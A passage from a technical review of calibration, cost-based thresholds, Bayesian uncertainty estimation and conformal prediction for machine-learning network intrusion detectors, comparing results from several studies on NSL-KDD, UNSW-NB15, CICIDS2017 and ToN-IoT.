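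To check whether NSL-KDD's test file differs more from its training file than UNSW-NB15's does, Alalawi trained a separate classifier to tell training and test data apart. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 on NSL-KDD and 0.81 on UNSW-NB15. Both test files therefore clearly differ from the training data, and a monitor that measured only the size of the change would have given little hint of which detector had failed. The unseen attacks are the most likely cause of the failure, although the two benchmarks differ in many other ways.

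XGBoost's errors on NSL-KDD are dangerous because it confidently classifies many new attacks as benign. As a result, its ECE is highest for the benign class, at 0.203. It detects only 8% of "remote-to-local" attacks, in which an outsider gains access to a machine, for example by guessing a password.

Recalibrating on familiar traffic does not help on new attacks. XGBoost's probabilities were already almost perfectly calibrated on that traffic, so temperature scaling left them nearly unchanged. It made the random forest's probabilities more extreme, which improved calibration on familiar traffic but made the model even more overconfident on the new attacks. Isotonic regression fitted on familiar traffic also considerably reduced the AUROC of both models on NSL-KDD.

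### Labels from the new traffic

Labelled examples from the new traffic greatly reduce calibration error. Isotonic regression gave the lowest ECE in five of the six cases. In the sixth, the random forest on NSL-KDD, Platt scaling did slightly better, with an ECE of 0.048. Temperature scaling fitted on the same examples removed only a third to a half of the error on NSL-KDD.

For XGBoost, isotonic regression also raised recall from 0.08 to 0.55 for remote-to-local attacks and from 0.64 to 0.77 for probes, while the share of benign flows classified correctly fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. Recall can change because isotonic regression adjusts each class's probability separately, so lowering an inflated "benign" probability can leave an attack class with the highest probability. For the rarest class, in which an ordinary user gains administrator rights, recall rose from 0.10 to 0.18, but with only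 about 50 test records, it varied by about that much between runs.

The full calibration sample from NSL-KDD has 5,636 labelled records, which few operators would have for a new attack. Alalawi therefore repeated the test on smaller samples, drawing 30 of each size:

| Labelled records from new traffic | XGBoost's ECE | Average F1 over classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.206 | 0.545 |
| 100 | 0.047 | 0.639 |
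| 500 | 0.035 | 0.669 |
| 5,000 | 0.040 | 0.677 |

One hundred labelled records remove about three-quarters of the calibration error, but each sample contains 43 benign records and 57 attacks, the same class proportions as the test file. On a network where one flow in 10,000 is an attack, an operator who labelled 100 random flows would have a 99% chance of finding no attacks, and would have to label about 570,000 to expect 57. Labelling only the flows that score highly would require far fewer labels, but it would miss the new attacks that the detector classifies as benign with high confidence. Each sample of 100 also covers at most eight of the 17 new attack types and contains none of the rarest class, so the low overall ECE does not mean that the probabilities are right for every kind of attack.

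### Withholding one attack family at a time

In a more controlled comparison, Alalawi removed one attack family at a time from UNSW-NB15's training data and measured how often a two-class XGBoost detector still flagged it. Recall stayed at 0.98 or higher for six of the seven families tested, including denial of service, reconnaissance and worms. It fell from 0.90 to 0.40 for the seventh, Fuzzers, which are attacks that send a program large amounts of random input to make it fail. On average, the detector gave these attacks a 0.59 probability of being benign.

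Fuzzers are also the family that most resembles benign traffic. A classifier trained to separate Fuzzers from benign traffic reached an AUROC of 0.942, compared with at least 0.997 for every other family. How much a family differed from other attacks mattered less, since the detector caught shellcode and worms, which are at least as distinct from the other families as Fuzzers are. This correlation rests on one failing family, as Alalawi acknowledges. The six successes may also overstate how well the detector handles new attacks, because Flood and colleagues found that several of this dataset's categories overlap heavily. A detector that never trained on "Backdoor" flows may have trained on very similar ones under another name.

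Alalawi then recalibrated the detector on labelled traffic that included Fuzzers, but recall on them fell further, from 0.40 to 0.34. In a two-class detector, recalibration changes the probability assigned to each score but does not rank any attack above a benign flow that scored higher. If Fuzzers share their scores with many benign flows, the correct probability for those scores may well be below 0.5, and a detector that alerts at 0.5 will miss them even with accurate probabilities. The detector would have to learn something new about the two groups to separate them.

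### Choosing a threshold from costs

A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if missing an attack costs the same as a false alarm. Suppose a miss costs *r* times as much, and let *p* be the probability that a flow is an attack. Ignoring the flow has an expected cost of *rp*, and raising an alert has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. An alert is the cheaper choice when

*rp* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/(1 + *r*)

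If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. The earlier example counted the half-hour check for every alert, genuine or not, so its formula was slightly different. *Risk-Calibrated Bayesian Streaming Intrusion Detection with SRE-Aligned Decisions* (2025), which describes a statistical detector rather than a deep network, also derives its threshold from the relative severity of misses and false alarms.

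The formula works only if *p* is accurate. Alalawi calculated the average cost per flow on NSL-KDD's test file, counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 10:

| Probabilities and threshold | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities, threshold 0.5 | 1.97 | 2.12 |
| Original probabilities, threshold 1/11 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| Original probabilities, threshold tuned on labelled new traffic | 0.13 | 0.11 |
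| Recalibrated probabilities, threshold 1/11 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

About 43% of the flows in this file are benign, so raising an alert on every flow would give a cost of 0.43. XGBoost's cost is almost four times as high, at 1.65, when it uses its original probabilities and the theoretically correct threshold. Recalibration cuts that by 92%, to 0.13.

Most of this reduction in loss comes from a better threshold. Tuning the threshold on the same labelled sample, without changing the probabilities, also lowers the loss to 0.13, and for the random forest it works better than recalibration. When a miss counts as much as 20 false alarms, the random forest's loss per flow is 0.35 with recalibrated probabilities and 0.12 with a tuned threshold. The ECE averages over all predictions, so a low ECE does not guarantee accurate probabilities near 1/21, where this decision is made.

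Accurate probabilities still have some advantages. If the harm from a missed attack changes, the operator can calculate a new threshold instead of searching for one. A single threshold also could not have produced the better recall for individual attack classes. But tuning the threshold is simpler and about as good for an operator who only needs to decide whether to raise an alert, as long as the harm from errors is stable. Threshold tuning also works for a single class. In *A Calibrated and Explainable Bimodal Machine Learning Framework for Hybrid Intrusion Detection* (2026), lowering the threshold for one rare web attack to 0.30 raised recall from 0.40 to 0.64.

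The low costs in the table depend on how common attacks are in NSL-KDD. XGBoost's tuned cost hardly changes when a miss is weighted as 20 false alarms instead of 5, which suggests that nearly all of the cost comes from false alarms. If so, about a quarter of benign flows trigger an alert at the higher weight. That rate is acceptable when more than half of all flows are attacks. On a network with a million mostly benign flows a day, the same threshold would produce about 250,000 false alerts daily, so the operator would have to retune it on local traffic.

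### Calibration of neural detectors

Santillana ran a similar test on VX-One, a small neural network, and found a similar failure. VX-One has between 97,000 and 5.9 million parameters and processes one flow in about a millisecond. Its three outputs, or decision heads, estimate the probability of an attack, the attack family and the severity. Each has its own temperature where temperature scaling applies. Because the heads are separate, an operator can check the calibration of each, but it is still not safe to multiply their probabilities. If two heads estimated the probability of the same event and both correctly gave 0.5, the product would be 0.25, although the event would occur half the time.

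When Santillana split CICIDS2017 at random, VX-One and the supervised methods it was compared with separated attacks from benign traffic almost perfectly and had an ECE of 0.001 or less. Training on earlier days and testing on Friday's traffic raised the ECE of every method, whether neural network or tree-based, to between 0.39 and 0.45. VX-One's AUROC, averaged over three training runs, fell to 0.73, still above XGBoost's 0.64.

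Friday's traffic includes a flood of requests from many machines and a large port scan. The training days contained similar floods but no port scans. The Brier score is the safer comparison because some of Santillana's recalibration tables use the name "ECE" for a different quantity. On the flood, isotonic regression fitted on data from the training period improved the Brier score from 0.125 to 0.056, so recalibrating on familiar traffic can work when the attack is of a familiar kind. On the port scan, VX-One's AUROC was only 0.56 and its Brier score was 0.539. A detector that gave every flow the same probability, equal to the true share of attacks, would have had a Brier score of 0.247. Recalibrating with labels from the flood improved VX-One's score only to 0.504.

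Santillana also withheld whole attack families. On UNSW-NB15, VX-One ranked eight of the nine withheld families well above benign traffic, with an AUROC of at least 0.95. The ninth, Fuzzers, reached 0.85, and no other method exceeded 0.87 on it, which agrees with what Alalawi found. On CICIDS2017, withholding reconnaissance reduced the AUROC to 0.43, so port scans tended to score lower than benign traffic. For five of the seven families withheld from that dataset, the network usually chose "benign", and its median confidence in its chosen class was at least 0.999. Methods that estimate the model's own uncertainty try to catch mistakes like these, which no confidence threshold can pick out.

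Labels for the new family were more useful for retraining. When Santillana put the withheld reconnaissance flows back into training, marked as belonging to none of the known families, the AUROC for reconnaissance rose from 0.43 to 0.99. This doesn't test detection of an unknown attack, because somebody has already identified and labelled it. But it suggests that an analyst's first labelled examples of a new attack may be better used to retrain the detector than to recalibrate it.

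Santillana tested two commercial models sold as services for calibrated decisions, Jev and Microsoft-Decision-1, on 2,021 flows from UNSW-NB15. Both became available in 2026, and neither had been adapted to network traffic. Their AUROCs were 0.57 and 0.54, while VX-One, which had trained on this dataset, reached 0.98. Microsoft's model had a lower ECE than Jev, 0.118 against 0.265, but neither separated attacks from benign flows much better than chance.

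Recalibration has the same problem in malware classifiers. *Stress-Testing Structure-Aware Calibration of Malware Graph Neural Networks under Type Shift* (2026) tested neural networks that represent programs as graphs when the types of malware changed. The network without recalibration did best on all four measures. Its accuracy was only 0.58, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so rescaling the confidence values had little chance of helping.

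Other studies tested calibration under easier conditions than unseen attacks, or measured detection instead of calibration. *Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation for Trustworthy Deep IoT Attack Detection* (Pal, Islam and Liew, 2025) presents a lightweight deep network that detects attacks on connected devices such as cameras and sensors. It evaluates the network's calibration on the IoT-23 dataset and under distribution shift, and reports better results than earlier detectors. The abstract does not mention unseen attacks, and results on UNSW-NB15 show that a detector can stay almost as well calibrated under one kind of shift and still fail on a withheld attack family. The bimodal framework did withhold attack families, and its random forest detected 99.87% of one kind of password guessing and 90.17% of one denial-of-service attack. However, a detector can have high detection rates even when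 its probabilities are badly wrong.

In *A Federated Calibration Framework for ML-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Talpini, Civiero and colleagues addressed the shortage of labels at any one site. Ten simulated organisations each fitted Platt scaling to their own traffic and sent only the resulting *a* and *b* values, not the traffic records, to a server, which averaged them and sent them back. The shared calibrator had a lower ECE than calibrators fitted at each site alone, especially when the sites saw different attacks, and came close to one fitted on all the sites' data. Fifty examples per class worked about as well as 1,000, except for rare classes such as ransomware, which remained poorly calibrated either way. The underlying detector was XGBoost rather than a deep network, and the experiments included no unseen attacks. The calibration samples contained equal numbers of every class,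 and *b* absorbs the base rate, so an organisation would have to correct *b* for the attacks' true frequency before using the probabilities on live traffic.

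## A Bayesian neural network that reports its own uncertainty

Recalibration needs labelled examples of an attack, so a detector may confidently call a new attack benign long before anybody has labelled it. Bayesian neural networks can catch some of these mistakes earlier. They use many networks that all fit the training data, and treat disagreement among them as a sign that a flow is unfamiliar.

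### Averaging over many networks

Training an ordinary neural network produces a single value for each weight. Other values would have fitted the training data about as well, and the resulting networks may give different outputs for a flow unlike any in that data. Suppose every port scan in the training data was fast and used small packets. One network may recognise scans by their speed and another by their packet size. Both classify every training flow correctly, but only the second detects a slow scan with small packets.

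A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights *w*. Before training, this is the prior *p*(*w*), usually a bell curve around zero for each weight. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the training data *D* to give the posterior *p*(*w* | *D*), which favours weights that fit the data. The prediction for a flow *x* is an average over all possible weights, in proportion to their posterior probability:

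*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*) *p*(*w* | *D*) d*w*

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a network of useful size. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution *q*, typically a separate bell curve for each weight. Training adjusts the centre and width of every curve to minimise

KL(*q* ‖ *p*(*w*)) − E[log *p*(*D* | *w*)]

The expectation E is high when weights drawn from *q* explain the training data well. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far *q* is from the prior, so it discourages curves narrower than the data justify. To classify a flow, the software draws a complete set of weights from *q* and runs the network, repeats both steps perhaps ten times, and averages the softmax outputs.

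Separate curves can't represent how a change in one weight may compensate for a change in another. *q* also usually settles around a single good solution, so it tends to understate how much plausible networks disagree. A common alternative is a deep ensemble, in which researchers train the same network several times from different starting points and average the results.

### Separating ambiguity from disagreement

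Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes:

H(*p*) = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

It is 0 when one class has all the probability, and 1 bit when two classes have half each. For *N* sampled networks with predictions *p*ᵢ, the entropy of the average prediction splits into two parts:

H[(1/*N*) Σᵢ *p*ᵢ] = (1/*N*) Σᵢ H[*p*ᵢ] + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average of the separate entropies is the aleatoric part, which is high when each network's prediction is close to even. The remainder I is the epistemic part, which is high when the networks are individually confident but disagree. It also equals the information that the flow's true label would provide about the weights.

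Two flows can have the same average prediction for opposite reasons:

| | Every network gives 0.5 | Half give 0.99 and half give 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of attack | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Aleatoric part | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| Epistemic part | 0 bits | 0.92 bits |

The 50/50 predictions fit the nightly backup and the theft of files that leave identical flow records. Labelling more such flows would not help, but recording something else about them might. The confident disagreement fits the slow port scan, where a label would show which networks were right. (Researchers usually describe epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would reduce, although *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes this.)

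If every network assigns a new attack a probability of 0.01, the epistemic part of the uncertainty is zero, and the split doesn't reveal the error. This is most likely when the attack resembles benign traffic, but small Bayesian neural networks can also produce matching predictions for inputs far from the training data.

The amount of training data matters too. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, found that Bayesian methods were better than comparable non-Bayesian ones at spotting unfamiliar images when the networks had trained on 5,000 examples or fewer. That result may not carry over to intrusion detection, where datasets often have millions of flows and so leave less doubt about the network's weights.

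### Seven methods and two datasets

Talpini, Sartori and Savi (2024), in *Enhancing trustworthiness in ML-based network intrusion detection with uncertainty quantification*, tested seven ways of recognising attacks that are missing from the training data. Their baseline was a plain network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, which used the entropy of its softmax output to measure uncertainty. The energy method uses the same network's raw outputs *z*ₖ to compute −log Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ), and the result should be higher for unfamiliar flows. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) checks whether a flow's values in the last hidden layer fall in a region where training flows are rare. The Bayesian network has nearly the same structure as the plain one and averages over ten sets of weights. Talpini and colleagues also built a corrected version of it, UC-BNN.

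The other two methods are a random forest of 25 trees and the energy-based flow classifier (EFC), neither of which is a neural network. Disagreement among the trees gives an epistemic uncertainty through the same entropy formula. The EFC fits a statistical model to each known class and flags flows that fit none of them.

Talpini and colleagues used two datasets, CICIDS2017 and NF-ToN-IoT-v2 (ToN-IoT below). ToN-IoT has about 17 million flows and nine types of attack on connected devices. They removed addresses and timestamps, and withheld the rarest classes from training. On ToN-IoT they first withheld three: backdoors, ransomware, and man-in-the-middle attacks, in which an attacker secretly relays traffic between two machines. They then withheld six, and finally eight, which left only benign traffic and scans for training. Each withheld class contributed the same number of flows to the test.

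### Correcting the Bayesian network for distance

UC-BNN raises the uncertainty of flows that lie far from the training data, even when the sampled networks agree about them.

Ordinary layers can map very different flows to nearly the same hidden values, after which no later step can distinguish them. UC-BNN adds each layer's input to its output, so the layer computes *x* + *f*(*x*) instead of *f*(*x*), which helps preserve the differences between flows. It also uses activation functions that let negative values through.

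After training, the software collects the 64 values in the last hidden layer for the training flows, and estimates their mean *z̄* and covariance matrix Σ. For a new flow with hidden values *z*, it computes the Mahalanobis distance:

*d* = √[(*z* − *z̄*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *z̄*)]

This distance gives a deviation less weight in directions where the training flows vary more.

The threshold *d̃* is the 99.5th percentile of the distances in held-out data from the known classes. Flows within the threshold keep their original uncertainty. Any other flow receives an addition of

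δ = 2ε[sigmoid(*d*/*d̃* − 1) − ½]

where sigmoid(*t*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*t*)) and ε is the highest possible entropy, which for seven known classes is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. The addition starts at zero and approaches ε as the distance grows. UC-BNN adds it to both the total and the epistemic uncertainty, and reduces it if the total would otherwise exceed ε.

Suppose the ten networks mostly agree on a flow, with a total uncertainty of 0.3 bits, of which 0.1 is epistemic. If the flow lies at twice the threshold distance, δ is 1.3 bits, and adding it raises the total to 1.6 bits and the epistemic part to 1.4. The class probabilities don't change, so UC-BNN may still classify the flow as benign with high probability, but an operator who sends uncertain flows to an analyst would now send this one.

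The correction is not specifically Bayesian, and one could apply the same distance to a plain network. It fits a single Gaussian to all the known classes together, so a strange flow that falls between two classes may be close to the overall mean and get no addition. DDU reduces this problem by fitting a separate Gaussian to each class.

### Results on withheld attacks

AUROC here is the chance that a random flow from a withheld class gets a higher uncertainty than a random flow from a known class. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Talpini and colleagues also computed AUROC over only false-positive rates below 20%, where a false positive is a known flow, benign or malicious, that the method flags as unknown. This version equals the average share of withheld flows flagged over that range, so guessing gives 0.1 and perfect separation gives 1.

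| Method | AUROC, 3 classes withheld from ToN-IoT | Low-false-positive score, 3 withheld | 6 withheld | 8 withheld | CICIDS2017, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Energy | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| DDU | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Bayesian network | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| UC-BNN | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
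| Random forest | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| EFC | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

The Bayesian network does much better than the plain one throughout, and UC-BNN does better still. EFC has the highest AUROC when three classes are missing, but its low-false-positive score falls to 0.23 when eight are missing. The forest has the best low-false-positive score in three of the four columns. UC-BNN's scores are steadier, ranging only from 0.69 to 0.74 on ToN-IoT. This steadiness may matter more to an operator who can't know how many kinds of attack are missing from the training data.

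The forest also has a weakness that its score at low false-positive rates doesn't show. With eight classes withheld, its ordinary AUROC is only 0.80, barely above its restricted score of 0.78. Together, these scores imply that nearly a fifth of the withheld flows got a lower uncertainty than most of the known flows, so accepting more false positives would catch few of them.

Talpini and colleagues accept false-positive rates of up to 20%, which is far too high for a security operations centre. On a network with a million familiar flows a day, a 20% rate would produce 200,000 false alarms daily. With eight classes withheld, UC-BNN had the best detection rate at false-positive rates between about 7% and 40%, but even a 7% rate would produce 70,000 false alarms a day on that network. On CICIDS2017, every method caught less than half of the withheld flows on average over false-positive rates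 up to 20%.

The test also makes unfamiliar traffic look more suspicious than it is, because every withheld class was an attack. On a live network, unfamiliar traffic can come from something harmless, such as a new video-conferencing program. High epistemic uncertainty is a reason to inspect a flow, but how often such flows are malicious depends on the network.

### Rejecting predictions, saving labels and running time

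Uncertainty can also help with known attacks, if a detector passes its least certain predictions to an analyst. Talpini and colleagues tested this by discarding the most uncertain predictions first and measuring accuracy on the rest. For the forest and both Bayesian networks, accuracy rose throughout. For the plain network, the energy method and DDU, accuracy rose at first but fell once only the most confident predictions remained. Some of the plain network's most confident predictions were therefore wrong, and a stricter confidence threshold would have kept them.

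Another experiment used uncertainty to choose which flows to label. It began with 100,000 labelled flows from ToN-IoT, about 1% of the training data, and added 100,000 at a time. When the software picked the flows with the highest epistemic uncertainty, the Bayesian network needed about 11% of the training data to perform as well as it did with the full set. Plain networks needed about 35%. Picking by total uncertainty worked less well, presumably because it selects flows that would stay ambiguous even after labelling. On CICIDS2017, UC-BNN needed about 9% of the training data.

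The forest reached its full performance on ToN-IoT with about 10% of the data chosen at random, so a Bayesian network isn't the only way to reduce the number of labels needed. Even 11% of this training set is more than a million flows. The paper also states that at each step the model "is trained on the test set". This is probably a slip, but if it were true, the reduction in labels would be meaningless.

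Running ten sets of weights takes about ten times as long as running one. The Bayesian networks needed about 20 microseconds per flow on an eight-core workstation, compared with 2 for the plain network and 1 for the forest. At that speed a million flows take 20 seconds, which would be fast enough for many computer networks. DDU needs only one pass, as do evidential networks, which learn to output a measure of uncertainty directly.

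### A calibration table that cannot be right

One might expect averaging over weights to produce better probabilities as well as better rankings. Talpini and colleagues measured calibration on the known classes, using ECE and maximum calibration error (MCE), the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group of predictions:

| Dataset and method | Accuracy | ECE | MCE |
|---|---|---|---|
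| ToN-IoT, plain network | 0.918 | 0.777 | 0.839 |
| ToN-IoT, Bayesian network | 0.966 | 0.810 | 0.841 |
| ToN-IoT, random forest | 0.983 | 0.817 | 0.854 |
| CICIDS2017, plain network | 0.964 | 0.877 | 0.869 |
| CICIDS2017, Bayesian network | 0.990 | 0.860 | 0.835 |
| CICIDS2017, random forest | 0.990 | 0.875 | 0.874 |

An ECE of 0.777 is hard to believe for a plain network that classified 91.8% of ToN-IoT flows correctly. An average gap that large between confidence and accuracy would put its typical confidence at about 0.14. With seven classes, the largest softmax value can't be lower than 1/7, or about 0.14, so the network would have to spread its probability almost evenly over the classes for nearly every flow. Yet Talpini and colleagues describe plain networks as overconfident.

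The CICIDS2017 values are impossible under the paper's definitions. ECE is a weighted average of the gaps and MCE is the largest gap, so ECE can't exceed MCE. Yet it does for all six methods with calibration results on this dataset. For the plain network, ECE is 0.877 and MCE is 0.869. The values are means over 16 training runs, but averaging can't cause this, since ECE can't exceed MCE in any single run.

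In a 2023 preprint with the same title, the three researchers called the models "well-calibrated" because ECE and MCE were below 1, and concluded that recalibration was unnecessary. Neither measure can exceed 1. The published version drops the researchers' claim but keeps the numbers.

The mistake probably lies in the calibration code, in which case the other results can stand. AUROC and the rejection and labelling experiments depend only on how a method ranks flows by uncertainty, so they are still evidence that Bayesian averaging helps to pick out unfamiliar flows. But the paper gives no usable evidence on whether the Bayesian network correctly classifies 80% of the flows it scores 0.8. An operator would have to check that on labelled traffic and perhaps recalibrate the network.

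### Sampling the weights without bell curves

*Uncertainty-Quantified, Robust Deep Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Wong, Berenbeim et al., 2023) uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo instead of variational inference. This method simulates a moving particle whose position represents the network's weights and whose potential energy is low where the weights fit the data and the prior. Momentum carries the particle to distant weights that are still plausible, and an accept-or-reject step corrects for errors in the simulation. The positions it visits approximate a sample from the posterior, and the method does not assume a separate bell curve for each weight.

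The networks classified packets from CICIDS2017 and UNSW-NB15 using up to 1,500 bytes of each packet's contents. Better sampling did not reliably improve detection. For one type of network on CICIDS2017, it cut the share of packets labeled benign that were actually attacks from 45% to 4%, but on UNSW-NB15 it raised that share from 4% to 16%. Wong and colleagues deliberately did not tune the networks.

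They then withheld all denial-of-service attacks. For each packet, every sampled network gives a certainty, the gap between its two highest class probabilities. A statistical test compares these certainties with those of correctly classified packets, and the packet is flagged if they differ from the usual pattern or match the pattern for several classes at once. One withheld packet matched both "infiltration" and "benign", which are mutually exclusive.

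On CICIDS2017, this rule flagged 89.1% of the withheld packets at a 5% significance level and 86.9% at 0.1%. Part of the rule flags a packet when the test finds no significant difference, which happens more often at a stricter level, so the significance level doesn't limit false positives in the usual way. Wong and colleagues don't report how often the rule wrongly flags known traffic, so the 89.1% is weak evidence that it works well. They also found that the Bayesian networks take a lot of computation to run.

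### Bayesian autoencoders

All of these networks need labelled attacks for training, but a Bayesian autoencoder needs only normal data. It also estimates the uncertainty of its reconstruction error, the same kind of score that Kitsune outputs.

Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Bayesian autoencoders with uncertainty quantification*, sampled *M* autoencoders from an approximate posterior. Each produces its own reconstruction error for an input. One way to convert the error into an "anomaly probability" *p*ₘ is to take the share of training inputs with an error no higher than this one. If *p̄* is the average over the autoencoders, the uncertainty again has two parts:

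*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = mean[*p*ₘ(1 − *p*ₘ)] + variance(*p*ₘ)

The aleatoric part is the mean of *p*(1 − *p*) across the autoencoders, where *p* is each one's output, and the epistemic part is the variance of *p*. If every autoencoder gives 0.5, the aleatoric part is 0.25 and the epistemic part is 0. If half give 0.99 and half give 0.01, the aleatoric part is about 0.01 and the epistemic part is about 0.24. With a single autoencoder the variance is always zero, so an ordinary detector like Kitsune has no epistemic part to report. The total depends only on the mean output *p̄*, so only the split adds information.

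The anomaly probability, like other scores that come from benign data alone, is a rank among normal inputs, not the chance of an attack. A flow with the median benign error gets 0.5 and therefore the highest possible uncertainty. Yong and Brintrup suggest flagging inputs at some threshold of 0.5 or above, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag about half of all benign flows. They found that the scaling of Kriegel and colleagues, which gives 0 to any error at or below the average, improved the uncertainty estimates. With this scaling, a quarter of benign flows would still exceed 0.5 if the errors follow a bell curve.

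Yong and Brintrup tested the method on general outlier benchmarks and two manufacturing datasets. *Towards trustworthy cybersecurity operations using Bayesian Deep Learning to improve uncertainty quantification* (2024) applies Bayesian autoencoders to UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017, aiming to reduce the false positives that security teams must process. Yong and Brintrup assumed the same amount of noise in every input. The newer model lets the noise vary between inputs and represents it in the autoencoder's compressed middle layer. Varying the noise makes sense for network traffic because a sensor that reports every ten seconds is far more predictable than a person browsing the web.

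Neither version fixes the problem Bouman and Heskes demonstrated, that an autoencoder can reconstruct an unfamiliar input almost perfectly. If all the sampled autoencoders reconstruct an attack this well, their errors are uniformly low, and the attack gets both a low score and a low epistemic uncertainty.

### Second models that predict errors

Another approach trains a second model to predict when the detector will be wrong, without changing the detector itself. Tran, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection*, extended an idea from *Uncertainty-Quantified Neurosymbolic AI for Open Set Recognition in Network Intrusion Detection*. Their detector uses a neural network to compress a packet's contents into 12 numbers, which XGBoost classifies. They ran it on labelled packets it had not trained on and marked each prediction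 as right or wrong. The second model learned to predict these marks from the 12 numbers and some information about the detector's output. The version that did best on most tests used SHAP values, which give each feature a share of the output.

Tran and colleagues compared the second model with the entropy of the detector's own class probabilities. They also withheld denial-of-service attacks from CICIDS2017, and a slow form of denial of service called Slowloris from ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of traffic from connected devices. The table gives the AUROC and the share of errors or withheld attacks caught at a false-positive rate of 5%:

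| Test | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, second model | Share caught, entropy | Share caught, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on known classes, CICIDS2017 | 0.895 | 0.925 | 0.400 | 0.536 |
| Errors on known classes, ACI-IoT-2023 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.529 | 0.559 |
| Withheld attacks, CICIDS2017 | 0.723 | 0.745 | 0.212 | 0.145 |
| Withheld attacks, ACI-IoT-2023 | 0.919 | 0.938 | 0.462 | 0.590 |

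The second model is better at finding errors on known classes, which is what it was trained to do. On CICIDS2017, its AUROC for unknown attacks is slightly higher than plain entropy's, but at a 5% false-positive rate it catches 14.5% of the withheld attacks, while entropy catches 21.2%. This contradicts Tran and colleagues' conclusion that the model is also consistently better on unknown attacks. Because it learned from mistakes on familiar traffic, it may not recognise the mistakes that a new attack causes.

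Its output also needs correcting before anyone reads it as a probability of error. Tran and colleagues trained it on one wrong prediction for every five right ones, so errors made up 17% of its training data. For a detector that is wrong 3% of the time, the uncorrected output would be much too high.

When a second model predicts an error, the system still has to handle the alert. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (2023) describes SPROUT, a wrapper that combines several uncertainty measures and withholds any output it predicts is wrong. The surrounding system then receives no answer, which it can handle easily if it has a safe default. An intrusion detector has no safe default, because ignoring the flow may let an attack through and blocking it may cut off a legitimate user, so the flow goes back into the analysts' queue.

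## Conformal prediction: label sets and false-alarm rates with a guarantee

Conformal prediction limits how often a detector makes a particular kind of error, even if its probabilities are inaccurate. It ranks each new event's score against the scores of a held-out calibration sample of past events. Only the ranks matter, so the method works with any detector and any distribution of scores. The limit holds only if new events resemble the calibration sample, and attackers or ordinary changes in traffic can make them differ.

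### Converting an anomaly score into a p-value

Suppose an operator has scored *n* benign events that the detector did not train on. The conformal p-value of a new event with score *s* is

*p* = (1 + number of benign scores at least as high as *s*) / (*n* + 1)

If the new event is also benign, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *n* + 1 scores. For any level α, this gives

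P(*p* ≤ α | benign) ≤ α

With 9,999 benign scores, *p* is 0.0001 only if the new score is higher than all of them. A benign event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring that high, so an operator who alerts at *p* ≤ 0.0001 can expect about 100 false alarms per million benign events. With *n* benign scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so the same rule would never raise an alert with only 999 scores.

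Kitsune's simplest threshold is also the highest benign score, but that score is recorded during training, while the network is still changing, so the ranking argument does not apply. The percentile thresholds of many newer autoencoders are close to conformal ones if the scores come from held-out traffic. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) describes how Massaad and colleagues reinterpreted one such threshold, in an in-vehicle network detector, as a conformal quantile. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that without a conformal threshold, operators often learn the false-alarm rate only after deployment.

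Like the curve fitted to Kitsune's benign scores, a p-value does not give the probability of an attack, because it uses neither the base rate nor attack scores. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes a detector based on reconstruction error. With α = 0.001 and one reading every ten seconds, the paper expects a false alarm about every three hours, but it cautions that the threshold does not prove that attacks can be separated from normal data.

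### What the ranking argument assumes

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration events and the new event is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but network traffic often isn't. On a network with a million events a day, a calibration sample of 9,999 consecutive events covers about 15 minutes. A sample from a Tuesday morning contains no nightly backup, so the backup may score higher than every event in the sample. False alarms also tend to come in bursts, because consecutive events are often alike.

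Even when events are exchangeable, the guarantee holds only on average over the calibration samples an operator might have drawn. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn that an operator with a single "unlucky" sample can get too many false alarms indefinitely. With 9,999 calibration scores and a target rate of α = 0.0001, the chance that the long-run false-alarm rate is more than double the target is 0.9998⁹⁹⁹⁹, or about 14%. With 99,999 scores, it is about 0.5%. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that keep to the target for, say, 90% of calibration samples, but these can detect fewer outliers.

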